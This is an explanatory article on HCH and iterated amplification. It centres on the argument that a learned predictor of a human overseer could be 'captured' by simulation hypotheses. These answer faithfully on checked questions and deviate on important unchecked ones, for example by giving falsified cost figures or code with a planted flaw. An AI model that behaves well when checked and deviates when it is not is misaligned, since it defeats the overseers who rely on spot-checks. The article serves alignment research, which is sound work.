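# Captured predictions of human overseers in HCH and iterated amplification

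## What are HCH and iterated amplification, and why do they need a predictor of a human?

HCH and iterated amplification are related proposals in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed both, and worked on iterated amplification at OpenAI. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure in which a person answers a question with help from copies of the same person, who may consult further copies. Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning system to approximate such a procedure. Both are meant to handle questions too large for any one human while keeping human judgement as the source of every decision.

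HCH and iterated amplification address a problem of supervision. A machine-learning system needs a training signal, such as labels, demonstrations or scores, and for some tasks nobody can supply one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system. A person's judgement of a whole transit plan may be far from the best available, and waiting to see how the transit system turns out yields new data only after ten years. Developers could instead train on something measurable, such as reported user satisfaction, but a machine-learning system that optimises hard for satisfaction scores may learn to manipulate the users who give them.

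### Imitating one person

Imitation learning trains a system to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation. Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), places imitation learning at the cautious end of training methods. A system that learns from rewards can discover strategies that no human would think of, including bad ones that happen to score well. To the extent that imitation succeeds, the system does only the kinds of things people do, but this also limits it to what people are able to do. HCH and iterated amplification are attempts to exceed that limit while preserving the caution of imitation learning.

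In question-answering, H is the function that maps each question x to a probability distribution H(x) over the answers a particular person might give. H(x) is a distribution because she may answer the same question differently at another time. The "question" is everything she has in front of her when she replies, including the wording, any documents and any notes from helpers. An imitator is a learned function Ĥ that approximates H. If she would recommend the harbour route with probability 0.7 and the station route with probability 0.3, an imitator that gives 0.68 and 0.32 approximates H well on that question. The developer never sees H itself, only single answers drawn from it, on questions she has actually been asked.

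Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a more general case, in which a demonstrator picks actions in an environment that never restarts and each choice may depend on the entire history. They stress that imitation differs from ordinary supervised learning because the imitator's outputs change the situations it meets next. The same happens in question-answering when a predicted answer feeds into a longer piece of reasoning, since later questions then depend on that answer and may look unlike anything in the training data.

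### HCH

Christiano's definition, in *Humans consulting HCH*, begins with a person who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as she would answer it. Now let the person whom the machine imitates have the machine as well. Its answers become those of a person who can consult a machine, whose answers are those of a person who can consult a machine, and so on down. If H with a superscript M denotes the person with access to machine M, then HCH is the machine that satisfies

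HCH(x) = Hᴹ(x), where M is HCH itself.

Christiano offers HCH as a precise model of "a human's enlightened judgment", but he also calls it pretty problematic and says it has few competitors.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how someone might break up the transit question, which can serve as a small example of the recursion. The person at the top must say which of two designs is better. She gives three copies of herself one subquestion each: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with either. The copy with the usefulness question delegates again, asking which passengers each design serves well or badly, how much capacity and use to expect, and how fast and reliable it will be. The copy with the cost question delegates four subquestions, on construction, maintenance, non-financial costs such as disruption, and how to weigh money spent now against money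 spent later. The copy with the risk question answers it without delegating.

Answers then pass back up the tree. Suppose the bottom copy that got the construction question looks up comparable projects and reports that the first design will cost a fifth less to build. The copy above it weighs this against the maintenance estimate and replies that the first design is cheaper, though not by much. The person at the top reads three short reports and decides. The process took eleven short stretches of one person's work, and nobody had to understand the whole transit system. Value judgements are also spread through the tree, since the person at the top decides how much risk is worth how much money, and a copy two levels down decides how much weight to give the future.

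No one can run HCH with real people, because there are no copies of the human and the tree would need too many of them. If everyone asks ten subquestions, the tenth level below the top alone contains ten billion answers. Christiano therefore defines a runnable version. Given a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Each copy of the human in the tree is thus replaced by a call to P, which imitates the human. Christiano concedes that this system cannot be more capable than P, and he is unsure whether it would be as capable or whether its answers would still reflect the human's judgement.

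### Iterated amplification

Even with an imitator in every seat, a deep tree is expensive to run for each question. Iterated amplification builds up the same ability in rounds, and trains a fast model after each round so that the next one starts higher. A commenter sets out Christiano's notation under *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 post in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach was doomed:

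B(i) = Amplify(A(i))

A(i+1) = Distill(B(i))

A(i) is the fast learned model at round i, and B(i) is a slow system made up of the human and many copies of A(i). The process starts from B(0), the human working alone.

Amplification increases capability by letting the human delegate parts of harder questions to copies of the current model, A(i). In Cotra's example, the task is to be a good personal assistant. The human gives one copy the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the budget, then combines the results. Amplification must also preserve alignment. If each copy acts as a conscientious assistant would, the team should too, and the way of combining them must not introduce a goal that none of the members had.

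Distillation trains a faster model to reproduce the answers of the amplified system. It adds no new ability, but one call to the model replaces the work of a human and a crowd of helpers, so the next round can use many such calls. Distillation must preserve both the quality of the answers and whatever made the overseer trustworthy. In Cotra's terms, it must neither introduce "misaligned optimization" nor lose important parts of what the human values. Cotra compares amplification and distillation to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in which a slow search over possible moves improved on a neural network's first guesses and the network then learned to predict what the search would find. The rules of Go determine who won, whereas the only standard in iterated amplification is the way the human splits questions and puts the answers together.

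Expanding the two equations gives the same tree. A(1) imitates the human alone. B(1) is the human with helpers who each stand in for one human, and A(2) imitates that team. If each person uses exactly two helpers, A(n) imitates a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, as a commenter on Cotra's post calculates, so A(10) imitates 1,023. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of the amplification step, meaning the system that amplification leaves unchanged. Training reaches it only with a perfect predictor, which would require unlimited data, model capacity and time. With an imperfect predictor, each round adds some error, and how these errors accumulate is a separate question.

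Cotra assumes that the first distilled model is already close to human level. Commenters on her post thought this was a misleading account of Christiano's view, and the scheme does not need the assumption. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the model starts by answering at random. The human gets useless subanswers, so she answers the questions she can without help, and the model learns those easy answers first.

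Their version also uses a predictor of the human in a second way. Asking a real person for every training example would cost too much, so they train a separate "human predictor" to choose subquestions and combine subanswers as the person would, and use it to generate most of the main model's training data. The human predictor needs far fewer examples than a model learning the task directly, because splitting a problem is easier than solving it. On five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, it learned from 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposer, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples.

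The "human" in those experiments was a hand-written algorithm. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) said that the idea was in its very early stages and that the experiments left out a real person to avoid complications. The results show that the training loop can work when there is a good way to split up the problem. They aren't evidence about whether people can split up real problems this way, or about what a very strong predictor of a person would do.

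### What the predictor has to predict

Three different prediction targets are easy to confuse. One is the human's answer to a single question, after a short stretch of work and with whatever subanswers she has received. HCHᴾ consists entirely of predictions of this kind. Their great practical advantage is that anyone who doubts a prediction can ask the real person the same question and compare the answers.

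A predictor could also aim directly at the output of the entire HCH tree. It would probably predict HCH better than HCHᴾ does, because it could use any shortcut and skip the billions of intermediate answers. But no one has ever observed an answer from HCH, and no one will, so the predictor would have no answers to train on. Christiano argues that conventional training is impossible for a related proposal, in which a system maximises the score that HCH would give its output, because developers cannot supply feedback on those scores. Iterated amplification avoids this problem by moving one step at a time, so that each A(i+1) has to predict only B(i), a system that someone can actually run.

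Another possible prediction target is what the human would conclude after thinking about the question for a year. This is closer to what most people would want from an adviser, and HCH is partly an attempt to get the benefit of long reflection without anybody reflecting for long. But the target is awkward because each training example requires someone to think for a year, and the predictor must also get right everything that happens to that person in the meantime. Even if short stretches of thought can be predicted well, it is an open question whether many of them can add up to one long stretch in HCH.

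### The best possible imitator

Suppose, then, that the target is the single short answer, and that the developer has as good a learning algorithm as there could be. The usual model of such an algorithm is an inductor, a general learning system that predicts the next data from past data by weighing many hypotheses. Each hypothesis h is a complete recipe for the human's behaviour: for any question x it gives a probability h(y | x) to every answer y. The inductor gives each hypothesis a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to one, and predicts with the weighted average:

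P(y | x) = sum over all h of w(h) × h(y | x)

When real answers come in, Bayes' rule changes the weights. After questions x₁ to xₙ with answers y₁ to yₙ,

new w(h) ∝ old w(h) × h(y₁ | x₁) × … × h(yₙ | xₙ),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to", and a final division makes the weights add up to one again. A hypothesis gains on its rivals whenever it gave a higher probability to what the human really said. Cohen and colleagues use this rule for their imitator, and let the product run only over the steps at which the demonstrator herself chose, so that the imitator never treats its own guesses as evidence.

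Their toy example has a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each client, a restaurant has each of four yes-or-no features with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, or 531,441 hypotheses. Under some of these hypotheses, a particular client always gets a restaurant with a Michelin star. A single recommendation without a star to that client permanently reduces the weight of those hypotheses to zero.

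Half a million hypotheses about restaurants will not cover everything a person might say. To be fully general, the inductor has to use all computer programs as hypotheses, and it needs a starting weight for each. The universal prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so simple explanations start with more weight than complicated ones.

In an example with just two programs, the short one is 10 bits long and treats each of the human's yes-or-no answers as a coin toss, while the long one is 13 bits long and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. (Real programs would be vastly longer, but only the difference in length affects their relative weight.) The short program starts with eight times the weight of the long one because it is three bits shorter. If the human then answers "yes" every time, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the long program by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

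| Answers so far, all "yes" | Weight of the short program | Weight of the long program | Predicted chance that the next is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Four answers are enough to overturn the head start, and after ten the mixture predicts almost as the long program does.

The example also shows why theorists use this model to study the best possible imitator. The mixture is a sum, and one of its terms is w(h) times whatever h predicts. So the mixture gives the whole record of answers at least w(h) times the probability that h gives it. Measured in bits, the mixture's total shortfall against h is at most log₂(1/w(h)). For the long program that is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits in total, however long the record grows. Under the universal prior, this limit is roughly the length of the program. Any rival prediction method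 that runs on a computer is itself a program in the mixture, so it can beat the mixture only by that fixed amount. If something goes wrong even with this imitator, a better learning algorithm of the ordinary kind is unlikely to fix it.

Nobody can build the full version, since it would have to run every possible program. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time, which makes their imitator computable but, in their estimate, only marginally more practical. They also point out that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that there is no clear standard for choosing one. The choice hardly matters for two hypotheses as different as a coin toss and a strong tendency to say "yes", because the data soon outweigh the starting weights. But Bayes' rule shifts weight only between hypotheses that disagree about an answer someone has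 observed. If the two programs had agreed on every question so far, and differed only on one that nobody has yet asked, the odds would still be eight to one after a million answers. Because earlier answers can't separate such hypotheses, one about a simulated human, whose simulators choose the later answers, could capture a prediction.

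## How could a predictor of a human be captured by a simulation hypothesis?

The honest hypothesis predicts the real human's answers on every question, including the important ones. Under a simulation hypothesis, the observed answers come from a simulation or copy whose makers can choose later answers. If the simulation hypothesis is the shorter program, it starts with more weight than the honest hypothesis and keeps that advantage until the simulators choose an answer that the human would not give. When the imitator outputs that answer, it makes a captured prediction.

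Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that a story about simulators could be shorter than a plain description of a person at a keyboard. Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Solomonoff prior" is another name for the universal prior, and "malign" means that part of its weight goes to programs containing agents who would try to steer the predictions. A sceptical later post, *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), lists some of the discussion that followed Christiano's post.

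### A person in a sealed room

Jessica Taylor describes a case close to HCH in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Developers build an inductor and give it a sequence of bits from a sensor. The next bits will come from a person in a sealed room who thinks for a year and then reports her conclusions. A good enough reasoner could infer this from the earlier bits. The developers ask for the prediction at the start of the year and act on it, then feed the inductor her real report when the year is over.

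Taylor says that this probably isn't the best way to use an inductor, but it makes the problem easy to see. The developers get the benefit of a year's careful thought without waiting a year. But they can't check the prediction against the real report until long after they have relied on it, which is too late to help if the predicted bits are a manipulative message or code that the developers go on to run.

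An imitator in HCH predicts a person's short answers instead of the conclusions they would reach in a year. The argument applies to both because it depends on how many bits it takes to pick that person out of everything else a program could describe.

### The cost of pointing at one person

Xu lists four kinds of program that would predict what someone types next. The first simulates the person and her immediate surroundings, the second simulates the whole Earth, and the third simulates the whole universe from its beginning. Each of these outputs what the simulated person types. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and outputs what she types in their simulation.

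The universal prior favors short programs regardless of how long they run, and a program that runs for a very long time can still be short. For example, specifying 10^24 steps takes fewer symbols than specifying an arbitrary seven-digit number of steps. A program that simulates only the person must include a description of her brain and her room, which is enormous. A program that simulates the whole universe may need only the laws of physics and a simple starting state, because her brain arises as the simulation runs. Xu therefore expects the whole-universe program to be shorter.

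But the program must still locate the overseer in the simulated world. To do this it needs a bridge rule, a set of instructions for getting from the state of that world to the data an inductor receives. The rule must pick out one galaxy, star, planet, room and keyboard, a moment to start reading, and a way of turning key presses into bits. Specifying one of N equally simple items takes log₂ N bits, so picking out one star among 10²² takes about 73 bits alone. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of such agents, judges in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

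An indirect description can be shorter than a direct one, as Xu shows with an invented programming language. The language is ordinary Python, except that outside quotation marks it deletes every letter or digit not typed ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put normal Python in quotation marks and type the one command that runs quoted text, repeating each of its letters ten times. In the same way, the shortest description of what a person types might work by describing another universe where somebody has already found her.

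### Universes that contain simulators

The other universe can be very simple. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. If a universe like this runs for long enough, life that can reason and plan may evolve in it. Creatures with goals tend to gather resources, so they may control most of the universe late in its history.

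These inhabitants could then study their own physics and find that a very short program describes it. They would realise that anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior gives weight to that program, and that the program's output depends partly on what they do. If someone relies on the prior for an important decision, the inhabitants could influence that decision. Xu's example, which he calls contrived, is a civilisation that uses the prior to decide which program to write and run next. The inhabitants of the simple universe would want it to choose a program that shares their values.

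The inhabitants also have to work out where a program might read data from their universe. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron. But this program is too long to have much weight, so sensible inhabitants would look for simpler reading rules, such as sampling a cell that was switched on in the starting pattern. Because weight falls exponentially with program length, controlling a few small regions might give them most of the available influence. They can also write to many regions at once.

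The inhabitants can't see the output, so they can't tell which reading rule is right, but they don't need to know. Each combination of a universe and a reading rule is a separate program in the mixture. If the inhabitants write a prediction of the human's answers in a region that is simple to describe, the programs that read that region will fit the data, and the inductor will discard the rest. The inhabitants may not know whether "on" means 1 or 0, but specifying this takes one bit, and a program that reads a camera on Earth must specify it too.

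Simple reading rules also tend to start at the beginning of time, before anyone exists to write anything. According to Xu, Christiano replies that this counts equally against the honest hypothesis, which must also start reading late and in an obscure spot.

Another objection is that a program which predicts well and then turns manipulative must be longer than one which simply predicts well, because it has to include the switch. Xu answers that the program only has to describe the universe the inhabitants live in. They decide for themselves to predict accurately at first and deviate later, so the program needs no instruction to switch. Accounting for the chance that they choose this plan adds only a small complexity penalty, about 10 bits if one civilisation in a thousand would do it.

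It is less clear that such civilisations would try to manipulate the universal prior, because studying other universes would take computing power they could use for things they value directly. Rival civilisations might also push the same decision in opposite directions and cancel out. Xu replies that the computing power needed is largely fixed, while the number of universes to influence is large, and that the civilisation with the shortest description may far outweigh its rivals in any one version of the prior. He also notes that there is nothing to gain by manipulating the prior if everybody distrusts it and avoids using it. His replies make the motive believable for some civilisations but do not show how common it would be.

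### The anthropic update

To predict this human, the simulators must pick her out from all the other things they might predict, just as the honest hypothesis must, but they have the advantage that they can ignore nearly all of those things. Simulators who want influence care only about data that someone is feeding to an inductor to make an important decision, using a version of the prior in which the simulators' own universe has a short description. Christiano calls this narrowing the anthropic update. The inductor can't do it, because Bayes' rule with the universal prior weighs programs only by their length and their fit to the data. The developers know that they are using an inductor to make a decision, but the calculation doesn't include that fact.

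The comparison can be written down. Let A be the number of bits it takes to specify the simulators, including their universe, the reading rule and their choice to take part. Let f be the share of the prior's weight, over all data streams, that belongs to streams the simulators would want to influence. If they pick targets from that share in the same proportions as the prior does, then each target gets 1/f times its usual weight. The cost of our physics and of the bridge rule is the same for both hypotheses and cancels, which leaves

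weight of simulation hypothesis ÷ weight of honest hypothesis = 2^(S − A), where S = log₂(1/f).

S is the saving from the anthropic update. If S is 40 bits and A is 30, the simulation hypothesis outweighs the honest one by about a thousand to one, and swapping the two values reverses those odds.

Xu guesses at parts of both numbers. He supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that strongly favours a given civilisation, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits. For the simulators, he notes that the Game of Life takes as little as 6 bytes in a favourable programming language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the reading rule, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

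On their own, these figures favour the honest hypothesis by about 90 bits. Xu reaches the opposite view by comparing the simulators' description with the size of the data. He thinks the data that identify an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, and he considers even 1,000 bytes for the simulators small beside that. But the honest hypothesis must account for the same megabyte, so the size of the data favours neither side. The simulators could make up the 90 bits only through the rarity of inductors. Almost every place from which a program could read data is connected to no inductor, and simulators can skip those places. Skipping them saves 90 bits only if about one part in 10²⁷ of the prior's weight falls on places that are connected to an inductor. That is conceivable in a universe with 10²² stars, but Xu doesn't estimate the fraction.

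Christiano's 2016 guess was much more favourable to the simulators. He thought it plausible that, among programs that do anything interesting, more than one part in a million or a billion of the weight belongs to universes that such reasoners control. That puts A at 20 to 30 bits, and Xu's two guesses would then be roughly enough without counting the rarity of inductors. The outcome therefore depends on a few dozen bits in quantities that nobody knows how to measure. Xu's allowance for the starting pattern also assumes that 64 cells can give rise to intelligent life, which his essay does not establish. One reviewer, commenting under the essay, objects that the argument lacks a comparison between the number of universes full of simulators and the number of people who use the prior to make decisions.

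Kosoy's review of Xu's essay supports the argument with a story. A highly intelligent being wakes inside a chalk circle, and wizards explain that they have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands that world's laws, but it can't explain why it sees the world from inside the circle and not through the eyes of a milkmaid in a nearby village. Simulators who wanted to mislead a powerful being would choose this point of view. The simulation hypothesis therefore explains the being's viewpoint, while the ordinary hypothesis has to specify it in full, which makes that hypothesis more complex. Kosoy concludes that the problem can affect any strong reasoner that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, which would include learning systems quite unlike the universal prior.

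The anthropic update depends on the simulators knowing which version of the prior the developers use. Xu suggests that developers could use very precise historical data to choose the prior's programming language at random. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history to know which version to focus on. This would remove much of the update's advantage if precise history is hard to simulate and civilisations can't divide the possible versions among themselves.

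### Taylor's attempted repairs

The obvious fix is to let the inductor make the anthropic update too. Taylor considers a naturalised inductor, which models itself as a physical object in the world it is predicting. An ordinary inductor weighs the programs that could have produced x, whereas a naturalised one takes all the inductors in the world that have received x and predicts what such an inductor receives next. Its prediction therefore accounts for the fact that x is going into an inductor.

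But the prediction now depends on how many such inductors there are and who built them. Suppose alien civilisations spend resources on guessing plausible values of x. For each guess, they build naturalised inductors and feed them the guess, followed by bits that would give the aliens control if our developers acted on them. If there are 999 of these decoys for every inductor that developers built for their own purposes, then under most ways of reasoning about one's own position, an inductor that receives x has a 99.9 per cent chance of being a decoy, so it predicts the aliens' message. Taylor calls this "simulation warfare". It works only if the aliens are good at guessing x, but their guesses only have to match x about as often as naturally occurring inputs do, and far outnumber those inputs.

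Taylor argues that the aliens could capture an inductor even if it learned to disregard inputs from simulations, because they don't have to simulate anything. A powerful civilisation could use some of the many galaxies to build physical copies of Earth, which Taylor calls zoos. On each copy, a real person sits in a sealed room, and the aliens use nanobots to change what she says. The altered answer is then the correct prediction on most of the physical Earths where someone has fed x to an inductor, but the wrong one on the natural Earth.

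The inhabitants of a natural Earth may go on to shape a large part of the universe, while those in a zoo can affect only what their keepers allow. Taylor therefore considers weighting each inductor by the influence of the decisions that people make with it. If the natural Earth has a weight of a million and each of the 999 zoos has a weight of one, the natural Earth gets 99.9 per cent of the total, and the zoos no longer have much effect on the prediction.

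The developers have to choose the weights, though, and a small mistake in them would undo the repair. Suppose the formula treats some barren region of space as valuable. The aliens can give every zoo access to such a region with little effort, each zoo's weight rises to a million, and the odds return to 999 to one against the natural Earth. To avoid this, the developers would need to know which parts of the universe matter before they had an inductor to help them find out. Taylor calls this "a pretty hard problem" and is pessimistic about solving it, as Christiano was when they discussed it. Taylor also considers limiting the inductor's computation, but doubts that this would be enough, since a short and fast hypothesis could reason about zoos abstractly without simulating them.

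### Kosoy's two tiers

Kosoy replied in the comments that importance weights don't have to be written by hand. If aliens have probably made many copies of a person, that person is right to take seriously the possibility of being a copy. But if only the original's actions have large effects, the person should still act as though they were the original. Any agent that chooses actions by their consequences will do this automatically if it has the right goals.

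Kosoy immediately recognized that this moves the problem to how the agent learns the right goals. A common proposal is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from her behavior. If simulators can capture the system's predictions about the person, they can also corrupt the goals it infers from those predictions.

Kosoy therefore divides the problem into two tiers. The first is meant to bring the honest hypothesis close enough in weight to compete. Kosoy suggests letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code in a way that adds almost no bits to their length. A short instruction to find where in the universe this code is running would then replace much of the long bridge rule. Developers could also supply models of physics, or parts of the bridge rule, without counting them toward a hypothesis's length.

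The second tier is about acting well while both hypotheses still carry real weight. At most times they agree about what the human will do, so the agent can be confident. They can't disagree all the time, because each observed disagreement reduces the weight of the hypothesis that was wrong. Kosoy expects attackers to delay the disagreements until after any period of passive observation. She proposes that the agent infer the human's goals while giving very little weight to times when its predictions are uncertain. The agent would learn the human's instrumental goals for the near future, meaning things the human wants as steps towards something else, such as keeping options open and staying in control of the human's machines, but not what the human would value after long reflection.

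Taylor agreed that inferring goals only pushes the problem to another level, and compared the second tier to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner must either give an accurate answer or admit that it doesn't know. Taylor thought this a decent approach if instrumental goals are enough and some bootstrapping procedure builds on them. Iterated amplification is a procedure of that general kind. With this approach, however, the developers in the sealed-room example would never get their year of reflection in advance, because the agent disregards late, uncertain answers.

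The second tier also relies heavily on the first. In a later discussion under Xu's essay, a commenter pointed out that caution about uncertain predictions is useless if simulation hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight, since the inductor is then hardly uncertain. For caution to help, the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of its rival. By then Kosoy had proposed a theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses need no bridge rules. She argued that it takes away the "astronomical advantage" of simulation hypotheses without eliminating them. The commenter agreed that this removes one advantage but thought the simulators would keep another by concentrating on the decisions that matter most. Kosoy replied that, without bridge rules, only the laws of physics remain to explain. She argued that a simulation hypothesis explains those no better than the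 honest one does, but the two did not settle the matter.

### A captured answer inside HCH

In HCHᴾ, the version of HCH that could be run, an imitator of the human answers at every node of the tree. Suppose the tree is working on the choice between two transit designs, and that a simulation hypothesis holds nine-tenths of the imitator's weight and a second hypothesis holds the rest. The simulators don't care about most questions, so on those both hypotheses predict what the human would say, and the answers are the same as they would be without simulators.

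Then the imitator is asked a question the simulators care about, whether to take the harbour route or the station route. The honest hypothesis gives the harbour route the human's probability of 0.7, but the simulators have chosen the station route and give the harbour route only 0.01. The imitator's probability for the harbour route is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.08, so it will almost certainly recommend the station route.

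The wording of a captured report can look normal. Simulators who can predict the human accurately can also write in her style, with her usual doubts and her way of citing comparable projects. A captured report on construction costs might say that the first design will cost a fifth more, where she would have said a fifth less. If the question were about software, the answer might be working code with one deliberate flaw. The copy one level up has no reason to distrust the report, so she uses it like any other.

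The developers could expose the substitution by giving the real human the same question and notes. But simulators who understand the developers' situation could predict which questions she will see. As the commenter under Xu's essay observed, they can answer all of those honestly and deviate only on important decisions that nobody will check.

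## Why does a long record of correct predictions not rule capture out?

A long record of correct predictions does not rule capture out, because simulators choose where the errors fall and can save them all for questions that nobody checks. This undermines the inference that developers could otherwise draw from a million correct predictions in a row. If they had drawn those questions at random from the same pool as future ones, they could be 95 per cent confident that the predictor errs less than about three times in a million.

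### Odds that agreement can't change

Under Bayes' rule, an observed answer changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they gave it different probabilities. So if a simulation hypothesis starts out more probable than the correct model of the human, and both predict the human exactly on every checked question, the simulation hypothesis stays more probable by the same ratio.

Suppose that the simulation hypotheses that match the human on every checked question have a combined prior weight of 2⁻⁸⁰, and that the honest hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. (These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.) At the start, nearly all the weight belongs to programs that predict the human less well, such as one that treats her answers as coin tosses. Her answers soon eliminate those programs, but the odds between the remaining hypotheses are still 2⁻⁸⁰ ÷ 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰, or about a million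 to one in favour of simulation. If the simulators all choose the same false answer to the next question, the mixture gives that answer a probability of 99.9999 per cent.

This argument works only if the simulators copy the human's probabilities as well as her usual answers. Suppose she would recommend the harbour route with probability 0.7, and the simulators' slightly imperfect copy of her gives 0.68. Each checked question like this reduces the simulation hypothesis's 20-bit lead by about 0.0013 bits on average, so about 15,000 of them would eliminate it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* acknowledges a related difficulty: simulators may need a very precise copy of our history, which would take a lot of computation. Xu replies that this might be easy in universes with a lot of computing power, and the universal prior does not penalise the extra computation.

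### The mistake bound

Real answers do limit the simulators whenever they deviate on a question that somebody checks. To find the limit, suppose first that the human always gives the same answer to the same question, and that the honest hypothesis predicts it with certainty. Let w be the honest hypothesis's share of the weight, and let p be the probability that the mixture gives to the true answer. Once that answer comes in, Bayes' rule changes the share to

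new w = w ÷ p.

Since p is never more than 1, the honest share never falls. Call it a mistake when p is 1/2 or less. Each checked mistake at least doubles the honest share, so after k of them the share is at least 2ᵏ × w, where w is now the share at the start. No share can be greater than 1, and therefore

2ᵏ × w ≤ 1, which means k ≤ log₂(1/w).

The mistake bound holds for any mixture that includes the honest hypothesis, no matter what the other hypotheses are or how strategically their errors are timed.

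In the example, w is 1 ÷ (2²⁰ + 1) once the coin-tossing programs and similar ones are gone, so the developers will see at most 20 more mistakes. The limit is 100 counting from the start, when w was 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because the mixture may also make mistakes while it learns ordinary facts about the human.

A single simulation hypothesis could not make all 20 mistakes by giving false answers with certainty, since the first one checked would reduce its weight to zero. The simulation hypotheses would have to take turns. Each time, just enough of them deviate to make up half of the total weight, and the developers' check eliminates that group while the rest continue to copy the human. Setting the honest hypothesis's weight to 1 gives these figures:

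| Checked mistakes so far | Weight left on simulation hypotheses | Honest share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,577 |
| 1 | 524,287 | 1 in 524,288 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 0 | all of it |

The bound doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. After a million correct predictions in a row, the simulators could still make all 20 mistakes. Even developers who check every answer can't infer from a clean record that the next answer is safe.

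A real person is less predictable than this, and even a perfect imitator will sometimes give a probability below 1/2 to what she says, so counting mistakes is too crude. The same limit still applies to the mixture's average total shortfall against the honest hypothesis, measured in bits. In the earlier transit decision, the human chooses the harbour route with probability 0.7, while the simulators give it a probability of 0.01. If she is asked and chooses the harbour route, the odds in favour of simulation fall by a factor of 70. If she chooses the station route, they rise by a factor of 3.3. On average the simulation hypothesis loses about 3.8 bits per check, so five or six checks like this would be enough to remove a lead of 20 bits.

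All of this depends on checking predictions against the real human. If nobody asks the real human a question, there is no true answer to use in Bayes' rule, and the weights don't change. The simulators can therefore deviate on any number of unchecked questions without using up any of the 20 mistakes they can make on checked ones.

### Two conditions for harm

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts on the LessWrong forum as johnswentworth, started an exchange about this gap when he reviewed Xu's essay in the comments. The forum's prize announcement, *2020 Review*, lists him among the winners for reviewing the essay.

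Wentworth thought that the argument for capture had to be "doing something fishy", because the universal prior is guaranteed, given enough data, to predict as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate. Simulators who deviate predict worse than that program, so they eventually lose their influence. This seemed to mean that developers only need to give the inductor plenty of data before they rely on it, although Wentworth noted that they could never know how much is enough.

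Wentworth then pointed out that the guarantee fails in worlds that contain another copy of the full inductor or that react to its predictions, because the full inductor is not computable. Someone could use a second copy to find out what the first will predict and then arrange for the opposite to happen every time. He concluded that capture depends on circumstances of this kind, and expected it to stop being a separate problem once researchers had a good theory of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

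An imitator avoids some of this trouble. Its answers in HCHᴾ affect which questions come next, but it only has to predict how the human would answer each question she is given. If some program can do that, the honest hypothesis is in the mixture and the mistake bound applies, however the question arose.

The reply to Wentworth gave a simpler account of when capture does harm. It requires two conditions:

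- There are important decisions on which the developers can't get feedback.
- Some hypotheses contain agents who can recognise those decisions.

More data doesn't help against agents who defect only on those decisions. The reply is almost certainly by Christiano, because elsewhere under the essay Kosoy credits "Paul" with noticing a loss of performance, a point this commenter had made while debating bridge rules with her. He doubted that a better theory of embedded reasoners would remove the problem, and thought it would remain if the inductor were replaced by a reflective oracle, an idealised device that lets programs reason about other programs that use the same device. But he agreed that the malign part of the prior isn't important if developers get feedback on all important decisions and have time to recover from a catastrophe.

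Wentworth liked the framing in terms of feedback but thought catastrophes were irrelevant. In his view, feedback matters because it lets developers tell which decision is correct. If they can do that for every class of question that a hypothesis might recognise, they can build suitable training data and remove the simulators' influence before using the system.

The answer, apparently from Christiano again, was that knowing the right decision isn't enough, because the developers must also find the questions on which the system would go wrong. They could search for these questions in advance, as in adversarial training, or wait for the system to fail and then correct it, provided that no failure is catastrophic. If they can do neither, the first bad answer may be fatal, even though they would have recognised it as wrong.

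In HCH, the developers can ask the human any short question in the tree, but they can't check billions of answers, and they don't know in advance which question the simulators are waiting for. The mistake bound therefore supports Wentworth's view about the questions that developers check, and the two conditions explain why the unchecked ones can still be dangerous.

### If the feedback is late

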